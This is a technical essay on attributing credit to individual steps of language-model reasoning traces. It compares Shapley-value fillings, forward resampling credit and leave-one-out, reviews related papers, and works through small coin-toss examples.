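The order determines when each step is added, and every step keeps its original position in the text. If the order is 3, 1, 2, the model first receives the third step alone, then the first and third with a gap between them, and finally the whole trace.

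Within one order, each change starts from the value where the last one ended, so the changes add up to v(N) − v(∅). Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Shapley Values* that this holds for every order and therefore for any weighted average of orders. A correct total therefore doesn't show that the analyst has sampled enough orders, because the credits would add up correctly after one.

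For a yes-or-no outcome, each recorded change lies between −1 and 1, so the standard error of a credit after M orders is at most 1/√M, or 0.1 after 100 orders. This bound holds even if each value of v comes from a single rollout, provided every order uses fresh rollouts. With a fixed number of rollouts, sampling more orders is better than evaluating each coalition more precisely.

### What goes in the gaps

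The procedure assumes that we can compute v(S) for any coalition S. If a trace has three steps and S contains only the first and third, we have to decide how to handle the second, and there are four main options.

The least compute-intensive way to remove a step is to delete it or blank it out. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a general version, Baseline Shapley, in which every missing feature takes a fixed reference value. A row of underscores is one such value. However, the remaining text may refer to something that was removed. If the third step begins "Doubling this number" and the number is gone, the change in the outcome reflects both the loss of the removed step and the effect of the damaged text on the model.

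Another option is to draw replacements without regard to the context. Lundberg and Lee suggested this marginal filling as a shortcut for SHAP, and many researchers now call the result interventional SHAP. For a trace, one could have the model write other traces for the same prompt, pick one at random, and copy its steps into the gaps. Steps copied from the same trace fit one another, but they may not fit the kept steps. For example, the copied second step may give a total of 15 just before the original third step gives a total of 12. Traces also differ in length, so matching the twelfth sentence of one with the twelfth of another is somewhat arbitrary. The method suits tables better, because each column has a fixed meaning.

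Conditional removal replaces the missing steps with samples that fit all the kept ones, as input marginalization does for single words. Researchers also call this on-manifold removal, because the model could plausibly have generated the completed text. Sampling is difficult because a language model generates text in order and cannot directly sample a second step that fits a given third step.

One might estimate a coalition's value by generating many traces and keeping only those that contain every step in the coalition. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this kind of conditioning gives all features equal credit when every value in the data is unique. Any one known value then identifies the original example, so the first feature in each order gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders divides it equally. Long sentences in a trace are nearly always unique, so this method would give each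 of n steps 1/n of the total, whatever the step contained.

A looser match helps somewhat. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) weights the examples by how close they are to the known values. The estimate is noisy if the criterion is so strict that few examples count, but loosening it includes examples that don't fit, and in the limit the method ignores the context altogether. Sundararajan and Najmi tried similar smoothing on a diabetes dataset and found that the credits changed with the amount of smoothing, with no clear way to choose that amount.

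The software package *shapr* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025), which computes conditional Shapley values, also offers a method that avoids filling in the missing features. It trains a second model to predict the first model's output from the known features alone. For traces, this would mean training a predictor on partly masked text, and the credits would be only as accurate as that predictor.

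The last option is left-to-right removal, which comes from the value function that Heskes and colleagues propose:

v(S) = E[outcome | do(steps in S take their original values)]

The "do" notation comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality and means that someone sets a quantity from outside instead of observing it. A falling barometer is evidence of a storm, but not if someone pushed the needle down. Setting a quantity affects what it causes, but not what normally causes it. In a trace, earlier text causes later text, so the computation follows the written order. It inserts the original text at each kept step and has the model write a new step from the text so far at each missing one. It scores the outcome at the end, then repeats the process and averages the scores.

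Heskes and colleagues designed their method to work with partial knowledge of causes, because analysts rarely know the full causal structure of their data. That structure is known for a language model. Each token depends only on the text before it and a fresh random draw, so the written order is the full causal order, and no hidden cause affects more than one step. This no longer holds if a provider conceals part of the reasoning, because the concealed text may have influenced several visible steps.

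### Where conditional and left-to-right removal agree

The two methods are closer than they look. Left-to-right removal produces a particular filling with probability

∏ over missing steps j of P(step j | prompt and all text before j)

Conditional removal multiplies this by a second product,

∏ over kept steps j of P(step j | prompt and all text before j)

and rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to 1. We can therefore use the same samples for both. For left-to-right removal, take a plain average of the outcomes. For conditional removal, weight each outcome by the probability that the model would have written the kept steps in that text.

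If S is a prefix (the first k steps), the kept steps come before any new text, so their probability is the same in every sample. The weights are therefore equal, and the two methods agree. Heskes and colleagues prove a more general form of this result for features added in causal order.

If a kept step comes after a gap, the weights favour fillings that make the kept step likely. Conditional removal therefore uses the later step to infer what the earlier one probably was, which left-to-right removal does not do. The weights can also be used to carry out conditional removal with an ordinary language model, at least for short traces. When the kept text is long, one or two samples will usually have almost all the weight.

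### A step that only repeats another

For example, suppose a trace has two steps. In step 1 the model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and in step 2 it repeats the number. The outcome is the number in step 1, so step 2 has no influence on it. In the trace we want to explain, both steps are 1. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses the same numbers for a model that ignores the second of its two inputs.

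| Kept steps | v(S), conditional removal | v(S), left-to-right removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Step 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Step 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The only difference is in the row that keeps step 2 alone. Under conditional removal, a 1 in step 2 implies that step 1 was also 1, so the expected outcome is 1. Under left-to-right removal, the model tosses the coin again for step 1 before we insert the 1 as step 2, so the inserted 1 can't affect step 1.

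The two steps can join in two orders. Under conditional removal, whichever step joins first raises v from 0.5 to 1, and the other adds nothing, so each step gets (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.25. Under left-to-right removal, step 1 adds 0.5 in both orders and step 2 adds nothing in either, so step 1 gets 0.5 and step 2 gets 0.

In this example, a replacement that ignores the context also gives 0.5 and 0. It differs from left-to-right removal if the outcome is instead the number in step 2. Step 1 then matters only because the model copies it.

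| Filling | Credits when the outcome is step 1 | Credits when the outcome is step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the context | 0.5 and 0 | 0 and 0.5 |
| Conditional removal | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Left-to-right removal | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

Conditional removal gives the same credits in both columns, so they cannot show which of the two numbers the outcome depends on. Ignoring the context gives step 1 nothing in the last column, although the coin toss settled everything. Left-to-right removal tells the two cases apart and also gives step 1 credit for its effect through step 2. (Blanking has no row because the example doesn't say what the outcome would be if a number were missing. With a real model, that would depend on how the model reacts to a blank.)

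Heskes and colleagues call a feature's effect through later features indirect, and show that a filling that ignores the context can capture only direct effects. They illustrate this with a model that predicts bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from the season, the weather and the long-term trend. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13 degrees. Ignoring the context produced nearly the same explanation for both days and gave almost all the credit to temperature. Their own method also credited the season, which affects rentals partly through the temperature, and explained the two days differently.

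### The dispute over the right filling

Researchers debated these fillings for ordinary prediction models before anyone applied them to traces. Aas and colleagues objected to SHAP's shortcut of treating features as independent. Real features seldom are, and they warned that the resulting explanations could be very wrong, even for a simple linear model. They considered the conditional expectation the right definition of v(S), partly because it minimizes squared error when predicting the model's output from only the features in S. In a simulation with three features and a linear model, all of their estimators outperformed the shortcut when the correlation between features exceeded 0.05.

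Janzing and colleagues replied that the shortcut was right and that attempts to improve on it had made SHAP worse. Their main argument is that an explanation of a program should give no credit to an input the program never reads, whereas conditional removal gives the unused input 0.25. They distinguish the program's inputs from the things in the world that those inputs describe. Obesity and blood pressure may be correlated in patients, but entering a different weight into the program doesn't change the blood pressure value. To find out what the program does with one input, we should set that input and draw the others independently of it.

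Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments with simulated data and smartphone sensor data, and found that the shortcut came closer to the true contributions. Neither these experiments nor those of Aas and colleagues settle which method is better, because each set shows only that a method estimates its own target well. Aas and colleagues measured errors against Shapley values that they had defined with conditional expectations. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and took a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times its distance from its mean, which is exactly what the shortcut computes for a linear model.

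The stronger argument for conditional removal, which Jullum and colleagues make, is that ignoring the context means running the model on implausible combinations of features that were absent from its training data, where its output has little practical relevance. The example of the unused input does not answer this argument. Even so, Jullum and colleagues found that almost all the available software computes only marginal Shapley values, so anyone who runs a SHAP library with its default settings is probably using a filling that ignores the context.

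0.25 is a fair measure of how informative step 2 is, because someone who sees only the repeated number in that step can predict the outcome perfectly. But it is wrong as a measure of influence, because changing the step would not change the outcome.

The argument of Janzing and colleagues depends on the inputs being separate, but the steps of a trace are not. Typing in a new weight leaves the blood pressure unchanged, whereas changing an early step in a trace changes what the model writes next. Heskes and colleagues also set features from outside, but unlike Janzing and colleagues, they let the change affect whatever those features cause. For text that the model writes itself, this reasoning leads to left-to-right removal. For text that the model only reads, such as separate blocks of instructions in a prompt, the inputs are separate, and Janzing and colleagues' argument for ignoring the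 context holds.

Left-to-right removal can still produce unrealistic inputs. In the coin example, it sometimes produces a 0 followed by a 1, which the model would never generate because the second value is supposed to repeat the first.

### Wrong signs, and cc-Shapley

Conditional removal can also give credit with the wrong sign. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. In their simplified model, both diabetes and the carbohydrates in the breakfast raise the reading, but the breakfast has no effect on whether the patient has diabetes. Once we know the reading is high, a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely because it is another possible explanation for the reading. Conditional Shapley values therefore give a large breakfast negative credit for diabetes, as if it protected the patient.

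Statisticians call this collider bias. Two independent causes become associated once we condition on their common effect. Common effects are frequent in traces, because any step that combines two earlier results is one. Suppose the model tosses two coins, in steps 1 and 2, and both come up 1. In step 3 it writes that at least one of them is 1. The outcome is the value of the first coin. If we keep only step 3, the chance that the first coin was 1 is 2/3. If we then add step 2, the chance falls to 1/2, because the second coin is enough to explain step 3. Averaged over all orders, conditional removal gives step 2 a credit of about −0.03 and step 3 a credit of about 0.06, although neither influenced the outcome. Left-to-right removal gives both steps 0.

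Martin and Haufe correct the bias by treating the feature under examination differently from the rest, which they call its context. They set the context from outside, but only observe the feature itself. Its contribution to a context S is

E[outcome | feature, do(S)] − E[outcome | do(S)]

and they average these contributions with the usual Shapley weights. The breakfast now gets a credit of 0, as does step 2 in the example with two coins.

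Observing a feature instead of setting it is meant for problems like diagnosis, where the outcome we predict is a cause of the features. Changing a glucose reading can't give anyone diabetes, so if we set every feature from outside, none of them gets any credit. In a trace, the outcome comes after the steps, so this reason doesn't apply.

Observing the feature also has drawbacks. In the example with one coin and a repetition, cc-Shapley gives 0.5 to step 1 and 0.25 to step 2. The unused repetition still gets credit because observing it reveals the coin. The credits sum to 0.75, although the outcome rose by only 0.5. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that their credits need not sum to the change in outcome, since the contributions no longer come from a single function v(S). For traces, their work is more useful as a warning about conditional removal than as a replacement for left-to-right removal,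 which avoids the bias and keeps the sum correct.

### Gao's experiment with blanked numbers

Gao's 2023 experiment on the numbers in a worked arithmetic solution used underscores, the simplest filling. It compared GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, with two older models.

Gao needed only one set of runs to compute the credits for every later number, rather than a separate set for each. A language model processes text from left to right, so blanks after a number can't affect the prediction of that number. One pass through a partly blanked text therefore gives a usable probability for every number in it, including the blanked ones, if one records the probability the model assigned to the true number at each underscore.

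To compare models, Gao took the credits for each number, set the negative ones to zero, and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. Some results were easy to interpret. For example, where the solution subtracts 20 from 23, the resulting 3 depended heavily on those two numbers. Gao measured how widely the credit was spread with entropy, which is zero when one earlier number has all the credit and rises as more numbers share it. The last column below converts the entropy into the number of equal shares that would produce it.

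| Model | Mean entropy (nats) | Equivalent number of equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 0.796 | 2.2 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | 0.967 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4 | 1.133 | 3.1 |

Credit was more spread out for stronger models. This fits the idea that stronger models draw on several places in the text at once, but the result comes from one sample of text and three models. Gao presented the analysis as less rigorous than intended and listed several limitations. Each number added to the analysis doubles the combinations, so the experiment left out the words. Text with underscores is unlike what a model normally sees, so the model's behaviour on it may not be representative. The credits need not match how information flows inside the model, and Gao did not think the method would be enough for a model that was trying to deceive its overseers.

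Two further problems affect the comparison between models. Rescaling the credits to sum to 1 removes their overall size, so a model that hardly used the earlier numbers could have the same entropy as one that relied on them completely. The models may also have reacted differently to the underscores. A stronger model may be better at working out a blanked number from the others, which alone would spread the credit more widely, even if the models used the intact text in the same way.

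A reader of Gao's post suggested replacing a number and all its later repetitions with a variable such as X, which seemed more natural than blanking single tokens. This treats all copies of the number as one player, so removing that player removes every copy, and the model can't use a remaining copy in place of a missing one.

### SalaMAnder and expressions in worked examples

*SalaMAnder* (2025) applies Shapley values to few-shot prompts, which show a model some worked examples before asking it a new question. The players are the mathematical expressions in the examples. The method removes expressions without replacing them and always keeps the words around them in place. Because the model didn't write the examples, the Shapley values show which parts of the prompt help, not which parts of the model's own reasoning matter.

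Sampling coalitions by size is a useful variation on drawing whole orders. In a random order, a player is equally likely to hold any position, so every coalition size has the same weight in the Shapley value. With random orders, however, the number of times each size comes up for a given player varies by chance. *SalaMAnder* instead samples up to m coalitions of each size for each expression, averages the contributions within each size, and then averages across sizes. It also stores every v(S) for reuse. The prompts with a single example had at most seven expressions, and so at most 128 coalitions, so one could compute the exact values instead. Sampling becomes worthwhile for the prompts with four examples, which had up to 16 expressions and therefore up to 65,536 coalitions.

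The published value function multiplies the average log-probability of the model's answer by 1 if the answer is correct and by 0 if it is wrong. Log-probabilities are never positive, so a wrong answer, which scores 0, can never score lower than a correct one. The accompanying text also mentions logits, the raw scores that a model converts to probabilities. Logits can be positive, so the code may differ from the formula. Anyone who reuses the method should measure a different outcome, such as whether the answer is correct.

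To test the credits, the researchers averaged each expression's Shapley value over many questions and counted the expressions in each prompt with a positive average. They then checked whether prompts with a higher count led to more accurate answers, using three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and five sets of maths problems. The average correlation was 0.51 for LLaMA-2, 0.33 for LLaMA-3 and 0.31 for Qwen2.5, but it varied widely between problem sets. On GSM8K, the average over the three models was between 0.61 and 0.70, depending on the number of examples, while on MathQA it was between −0.01 and 0.29.

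Even on GSM8K, where the Shapley values gave good results, counting all the expressions did about as well. With one example in the prompt, the correlation was 0.76 for LLaMA-2 and 0.70 for LLaMA-3 using Shapley values, and 0.76 and 0.71 using the count. The count usually did worse on the other problem sets, so the Shapley values do seem to add something there.

The researchers also edited the expressions with the highest and lowest scores in two prompts. They removed an expression, replaced it with dots, gave it a wrong result (2 + 3 = 6), or substituted a different calculation (4 + 7 = 11). Accuracy on GSM8K was almost always higher after editing the low-scoring expression than after making the same edit to the high-scoring one. This is better evidence for the credits than the correlations are, because it tests individual expressions, but it covers only two prompts for each of two models.

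Many of the edits to high-scoring expressions also did little harm, perhaps because worked solutions, like reasoning traces, often repeat earlier results. In one *SalaMAnder* example, about the average length of six strings, one line calculates a total of 480 and a later line uses the 480 again. *SalaMAnder* nonetheless plays down this kind of overlap, on the grounds that expressions tend to have distinct roles.

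## How resampling credit and Shapley values are related

Forward resampling credit is what the Shapley calculation gives if we add the steps only in the order the model wrote them. This holds when v(S) is the expected outcome under the model's own distribution, so that the model fills in the steps missing from S.

Take the coalition that contains the first t steps. To find its value, we keep those steps and let the model write everything after them. That is also how we find the prefix value, so v({1, …, t}) = Vₜ and v(∅) = V₀. Now let the steps join in written order. When step t joins, the coalition contains exactly the steps before it, so its marginal contribution is

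v({1, …, t}) − v({1, …, t − 1}) = Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁

which is the forward resampling credit. Bao, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *SPRM*, prove the same result as a lemma. They allow only orders that respect time, which leaves a single order, so the Shapley average has one term.

The result holds for both conditional and left-to-right removal, because the two agree whenever the kept steps form a prefix. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) proves that, for a given distribution of inputs, averaging over the conditional distribution is the only way to fill gaps that obeys the laws of probability. Filling gaps with underscores obeys those laws only for a distribution that produces nothing but underscores. So if we add steps in written order but fill the rest of the trace with underscores, the differences are not forward resampling credits.

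### Asymmetric Shapley values

Forward resampling credit is therefore an asymmetric Shapley value. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, brought the idea to machine learning from game theory, where such rules are known as random-order values or quasivalues. The definition replaces the equal weights on orders with weights w that the analyst chooses:

φᵢ = Σ over all orders of w(order) × [ v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ) ]

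As before, Pᵢ is the set of steps that come before i in the order. The weights can't be negative and must sum to 1. We get the ordinary Shapley value if every order has weight 1/n!, and forward resampling credit if the written order has weight 1.

Frye and colleagues suggest using only orders in which causes come before their effects. Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026), in *Beyond Shapley*, describe these as the orders that follow every arrow in a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Any step in a trace can depend on all the text before it, so only the written order qualifies. More orders qualify if we also want credit for three separate blocks of instructions in a prompt. The blocks don't cause one another, so they can join in any order before the steps join in written order, which gives six possible orders, each with weight 1/6.

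Asymmetric values keep three of Shapley's four axioms: efficiency, linearity and the null player axiom. Each holds for any single order and therefore for any weighted average of orders. Frye and colleagues describe asymmetric values as the only rules that satisfy all three. Strictly, this is true only if we also require that a step that never lowers a coalition's value never gets negative credit. Without that condition, a rule that gives two orders weights of 2 and −1 would also satisfy the three axioms.

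They give up symmetry, which Heskes and colleagues illustrate with the XOR function, which is 1 when two binary inputs differ and 0 when they match. Suppose a model tosses a coin in step 1 and another in step 2, and the outcome is 1 because the results differ. Knowing one toss leaves the chance of a 1 at 0.5, and knowing both raises it to 1. The ordinary Shapley value gives each toss 0.25. Crediting the tosses in written order gives the first 0 and the second 0.5, although they play identical roles and neither affects the other.

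Heskes and colleagues count this as a weakness, because assuming that one feature precedes another can move a lot of credit. They consider symmetric values safer when the causal assumptions may be wrong, but accept that asymmetric ones may be preferable when there is a clear order in time. In a trace the order is known, so this risk doesn't arise. A step that contributes to no coalition always gets zero forward resampling credit, but a step with zero credit may still contribute to some coalitions, as the first toss does in the example.

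Bao and colleagues prove the one-order result but don't use it to assign credit. They want to train a process reward model, which scores the steps of other models' reasoning, without running rollouts. To use the result without rollouts, they would have needed a second model to predict prefix values, and its errors could propagate along the chain. Instead, they turn each step into a list of numbers and train a small network to predict from the whole trace whether the answer is correct. They then move all the inputs gradually from an empty baseline to their real values and credit each step with its part of the change in the prediction. These credits also satisfy efficiency, but they explain the small network's prediction, not the behaviour of the model that wrote the trace. Error propagation is less of a concern with rollouts, since a bad estimate of one prefix value affects only the two credits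 next to it.

### The telescoping sum

In written order, efficiency takes a simple form:

(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (Vₙ − Vₙ₋₁) = Vₙ − V₀

Every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the credits sum to the last value minus the first. If the trace ends with its answer, the last value, Vₙ, is the actual outcome. For a correct answer to a problem that the model solves 40% of the time, the credits sum to 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, however many steps the trace has. A credit of 0.3 is then half of the total, although negative credits for other steps can push one step's share above 100%.

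There is also a limit on how many large credits a trace can have. Vₜ₋₁ is the average of Vₜ over everything the model might write as step t, so the expected credit of a step is zero before the model writes it. It follows that if we add up the squared credits in each trace and average over many traces for the same prompt, we get the variance of the outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome such as correctness, the variance is at most 0.25. On average, then, at most 25 steps per trace can have a credit larger than 0.1 in either direction, however long the traces are. (The limit doesn't carry over to the outcome of matching the trace's own answer, because that outcome is defined differently for each trace.)

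The KL scores that Bogdan and colleagues use do not add up in this way. Suppose there is only one wrong answer, and the chance of the right one rises from 50% to 70% in one step and to 90% in the next. The unfiltered KL scores of the two steps are 0.087 and 0.154, which add up to 0.241, but the KL divergence between the start and the end is 0.511. If the chance instead rises from 50% to 80% and falls back to 50%, the scores are 0.223 and 0.193, although the divergence between the start and the end is zero. The sum can be too small or too large because the logarithm of the middle distribution appears in both scores with different weights, so it does not cancel.

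If the two distributions were in the opposite order, the scores, averaged over many traces, would sum to the mutual information between the trace and the answer, which measures how much reading the trace reduces uncertainty about the answer. They still wouldn't add up within any single trace. In the order that Bogdan and colleagues chose, even the averaged scores don't sum to the mutual information, and a step that reduces a possible answer's probability to zero has an infinite score in theory.

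Filtering out rollouts that repeat the step stops even signed differences from summing to the change in outcome, because neighbouring terms no longer cancel. If repeats have the same value as the original step and occur with probability 0.5 at every step, each filtered credit is twice the forward resampling credit, so the filtered credits sum to twice the change in outcome. The counterfactual++ score of Macar and colleagues combines KL divergence with an even stricter filter, so it doesn't sum to the change in outcome either. Such scores can rank sentences, but they can't show that a sentence accounts for, say, a third of the result.

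### The step that joins last

Fixed-context leave-one-out credit, v(N) − v(N \ {t}), is the marginal contribution of step t when it joins after all the others. A given step comes last in (n − 1)! of the n! possible orders, so leave-one-out credit has weight 1/n in the Shapley value. For a trace of 144 sentences, the average length in *Thought Anchors*, that weight is less than 1%.

Forward resampling credit is also one of the terms in the Shapley average. Its weight is 1/n for the first and last steps, but only about one part in 10⁴⁴ for a step in the middle of a 144-sentence trace, by the formula for coalition weights. If the two credits agree for a middle step, it is because the step contributes a similar amount to many other coalitions.

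Forward resampling and leave-one-out give the last step of a trace the same credit, because the earlier steps that forward resampling keeps are then the same as the other steps that leave-one-out keeps.

*Explaining by Removing* treats leave-one-out as a value with all its weight on one marginal contribution. The same description fits forward resampling, but the two give up different axioms:

| Credit | Steps present when step t joins | Efficiency | Symmetry |
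|---|---|---|---|
| Forward resampling | the earlier steps | yes | no |
| Fixed-context leave-one-out | all the other steps | no | yes |
| Shapley value | every coalition without step t, averaged | yes | yes |

Leave-one-out, the Shapley value and forward resampling all satisfy linearity and the null player axiom. In practice, the first two need a precaution that forward resampling doesn't. If the kept steps include the one that states the final answer, removing any other step leaves the answer unchanged. It is therefore usually better to exclude that step from the game and have the model write a new answer for each coalition.

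### An experiment on brain signals

Frye and colleagues compared time-ordered and symmetric credits on EEG recordings of brain activity, each one second long with 178 time steps. Most seizures last 30 to 120 seconds, so a recording shows either a seizure throughout or none at all. The researchers trained a recurrent neural network, which reads its input one step at a time, to tell the two apart, and it classified 98.3% of the test recordings correctly. They then averaged the credits over many recordings to measure how much of the network's accuracy comes from each time step.

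The time-ordered credits fell about a hundredfold after the first 25 steps, while the symmetric credits stayed within one order of magnitude across the whole recording. Each recording starts at an arbitrary moment, so no part of it should be more informative than another. The early steps get nearly all the time-ordered credit because they come first and already provide most of the information the network needs, even though later steps could well be just as informative on their own.

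The telescoping sum made it possible to check the time-ordered credits. Added up to step t, they should equal the accuracy that the network gains from the first t steps. For each time step, Frye and colleagues trained separate networks on recordings cut off at that point, with five trials per cut-off, and measured the accuracy directly. The results closely followed the running sum of the time-ordered credits. (Accuracy here means how often one would be right by drawing a label at random from the network's predicted probabilities, not by choosing the likelier label.)

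The check supports the time-ordered credits as a measure of what each step adds to the earlier ones. It doesn't show that the symmetric credits are wrong, because they measure something else. The two sets of credits also differ in both the order and how the gaps were filled. The symmetric credits came from filling gaps without regard to the context, while the time-ordered ones came from a generative model trained to produce values that fit the kept steps. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference is due to the order alone, though the symmetric credits would probably have been fairly flat with either filling, since the recordings start at arbitrary moments.

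A trace is an easier case than an EEG recording in two respects. First, a language model can continue its own trace, but the network that classified the EEG signals didn't produce them, so a separate model had to fill in the rest of each recording. Second, the steps of a trace come before the outcome and help to cause it, whereas a seizure causes the EEG signal. Martin and Haufe found that asymmetric Shapley values behave inconsistently between problems where the features cause the outcome and problems where the outcome causes the features.

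### When all three credits agree

Suppose a model answers two questions, one per step. The first is worth 0.4 of the total score and the second 0.6. The model has a 50% chance of getting each right, and its answer to one doesn't affect its answer to the other. In the trace we want to explain, it gets both right.

| Kept steps | Expected score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| Step 1 | 0.7 |
| Step 2 | 0.8 |
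| Both | 1.0 |

Forward resampling gives step 1 a credit of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 and step 2 a credit of 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3. Leave-one-out gives the same credits, 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 for step 1 and 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3 for step 2. The Shapley value averages 0.2 with 0.2 for step 1 and 0.3 with 0.3 for step 2, so it also gives the same credits.

Game theorists call such a game additive, because the value of a coalition is v(∅) plus a fixed amount for each member. If a step adds the same amount to every coalition it joins, its weighted average is that amount, whatever the weights. With two or three steps, the three methods can agree on every step only if the game is additive. With four or more, they can also agree when the effects of different combinations of steps happen to cancel.

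The example is additive because the scores for the two questions add up and the answers don't influence each other. If a right answer to the first question made a right answer to the second more likely, v({1}) would be above 0.7, and forward resampling would move credit from step 2 to step 1. Most reasoning traces are not additive, because later steps use the results of earlier ones. When two methods that use the same value function clearly disagree about a step, the step's contribution depends on which other steps are present.

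### Can leave-one-out values be Shapley values?

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argue that leave-one-out values can almost never be Shapley values. They conclude in Proposition 3 that leave-one-out values cannot be Shapley values in any game where some player contributes to at least one coalition smaller than the set of all the other players.

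The example with two questions meets their condition, since step 1 adds 0.2 to the empty coalition, yet its leave-one-out credit and its Shapley value are both 0.2. (They also require v(∅) to be zero. Subtracting 0.5 from every value in the table achieves this without changing any credit.) So the proposition is false as stated, and the error is in the last line of the proof. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky correctly split the Shapley value into two parts:

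φᵢ = (part from orders in which i is not last) + (1/n) × (leave-one-out credit of i)

They then reason that the first part is not zero, so the Shapley value can't equal the leave-one-out credit. But the second part is only 1/n of the leave-one-out credit, and the first part can supply exactly the rest. For step 1, each part is 0.1, and together they make 0.2. The proof shows at most that the other orders contribute something, not that the totals differ. (Even the first part can be zero, if positive and negative contributions cancel.)

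Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's own Proposition 2 is another counterexample. It concerns a method based on attention weights, which determine how strongly a model draws on each token when it processes another. The method treats these weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest possible flow through the network. The players are tokens in the same layer, and a coalition's value is the flow that passes through its members. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky define the game so that removing a token lowers the total by exactly that token's flow, whichever other tokens are present. The game is therefore additive, and each token's flow is both its leave-one-out value and its Shapley value.

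The proposition is also too strong, because a suitable game always exists. Any list of credits is the Shapley value of the additive game in which each player contributes exactly its listed credit. The useful question is whether the two methods agree for the same v. They agree on a given step exactly when its leave-one-out credit equals its average contribution in the orders where it is not last.

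That will be uncommon in real text, so in practice leave-one-out can still give zero credit to two parts of a text that do the same job, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky warn.

### Orders of writing and orders of adding

Bao and colleagues give some support to the commenter who objected to the use of every order in *Shapley value attribution in chain of thought*. They argue that reasoning steps depend on earlier ones and can't be swapped, so the symmetry axiom can't apply literally.

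The orders in Shapley's formula are orders of adding information, which need not match the order in which the steps were written. Heskes and colleagues describe the calculation as moving from knowing none of the feature values to knowing all of them, one at a time. The steps of a trace can likewise be revealed in any order, though each has a fixed position.

The orders disappear altogether when we write the Shapley value as a weighted sum over coalitions. In a trace of three steps, the Shapley value of step 2 is

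(1/3) × (contribution to ∅) + (1/6) × (contribution to {1}) + (1/6) × (contribution to {3}) + (1/3) × (contribution to {1, 3})

The order in which the steps are written still matters through its effect on v, because left-to-right removal regenerates the missing steps in that order. Heskes and colleagues point out more generally that intervening on features already brings causal knowledge into the calculation, so there is no need to also restrict the orders in which features are added.

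The symmetry axiom applies only to steps that contribute equally, so it doesn't require steps to trade places either. If two steps contribute differently because of their positions, the axiom doesn't apply to them.

The order of writing is therefore a reason one might choose a single order, but it doesn't make the average over all orders meaningless. Research on how people judge causes doesn't settle the choice. Heskes and colleagues cite one theory that people imagine several scenarios, which resembles averaging over orders, and another that people trace a chain of events back to its root cause, which is closer to using time order.

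The objection applies more strongly to the coalitions than to the orders. Even when the Shapley formula is written without orders, it requires v for coalitions with gaps, where the model may have to continue from text it would almost never have written. Forward resampling avoids this problem by using only prefixes of the trace the model wrote.

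## Cases where the two disagree, and which answer is fair

The disagreements are easiest to see in traces short enough to work out by hand. In most of the cases below, a model tosses one fair coin in step 1 and another in step 2. Both come up 1, and a fixed rule turns the two results into an outcome of 1 or 0. If a coalition lacks a step, the model tosses that coin again, which is left-to-right removal. In leave-one-out, the model also tosses one coin again and keeps the other result. All three credits therefore use the same value function, so they can differ only because they use different coalitions.

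### Either step is enough

Suppose we toss two fair coins, and the outcome is 1 if at least one coin shows 1. This is like a model finding two separate routes to an answer when either is enough. Before the first toss, the probability that the outcome will be 1 is 0.75.

| Credit | Step 1 | Step 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward resampling | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Fixed-context leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
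| Shapley value | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

Step 1 settles the outcome, so forward resampling gives it the whole 0.25 and step 2 zero. Leave-one-out gives both steps zero, because tossing one coin again can't change the outcome while the other shows 1. Redoing both steps, however, would lower the chance of success to 0.75. Under the Shapley value, whichever step joins first adds 0.25 and the other adds nothing, so each gets the average, 0.125.

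Real systems show a milder form of the same problem. Moehle and colleagues simulated an investment strategy with seven features that they could switch on or off. Leave-one-out generally gave each feature too little credit, because removing one made little difference while the other six were still on.

### Both steps are necessary

Now suppose the outcome is 1 only if both coins show 1. When they do, the chance of success rises from 0.25 at the start to 0.5 after step 1 and 1 after step 2.

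| Credit | Step 1 | Step 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward resampling | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Fixed-context leave-one-out | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

Leave-one-out now gives too much credit in total. Redoing either toss would lower the expected outcome by 0.5, but the outcome rose by only 0.75 in the first place. (The figure is 0.5 and not 1 because half of the new tosses come up 1 again.)

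Forward resampling gives step 2 twice as much credit as step 1, although the coins have identical roles. This accurately describes how the chance of success changed. But it doesn't mean the second coin matters more to the result, because the credits would swap if the model had tossed the coins in the other order.

### Step 2 copies step 1

In the last two-step case, the model tosses a coin only once, in step 1, and copies the result in step 2. The outcome is the number in step 2. This resembles a trace in which a model works out a number, restates it, and takes its answer from the restatement.

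| Credit | Step 1 | Step 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward resampling | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fixed-context leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Leave-one-out gives both steps zero credit, but for different reasons. If we redo only step 1, the 1 in step 2 stays in place and still determines the outcome. If we redo only step 2, the model copies the same 1 again. Forward resampling gives all the credit to the toss in step 1, the only source of uncertainty, while the Shapley value splits the credit between the toss and the copy. This split occurs only if the outcome uses the copy, since an unused copy gets nothing under left-to-right removal.

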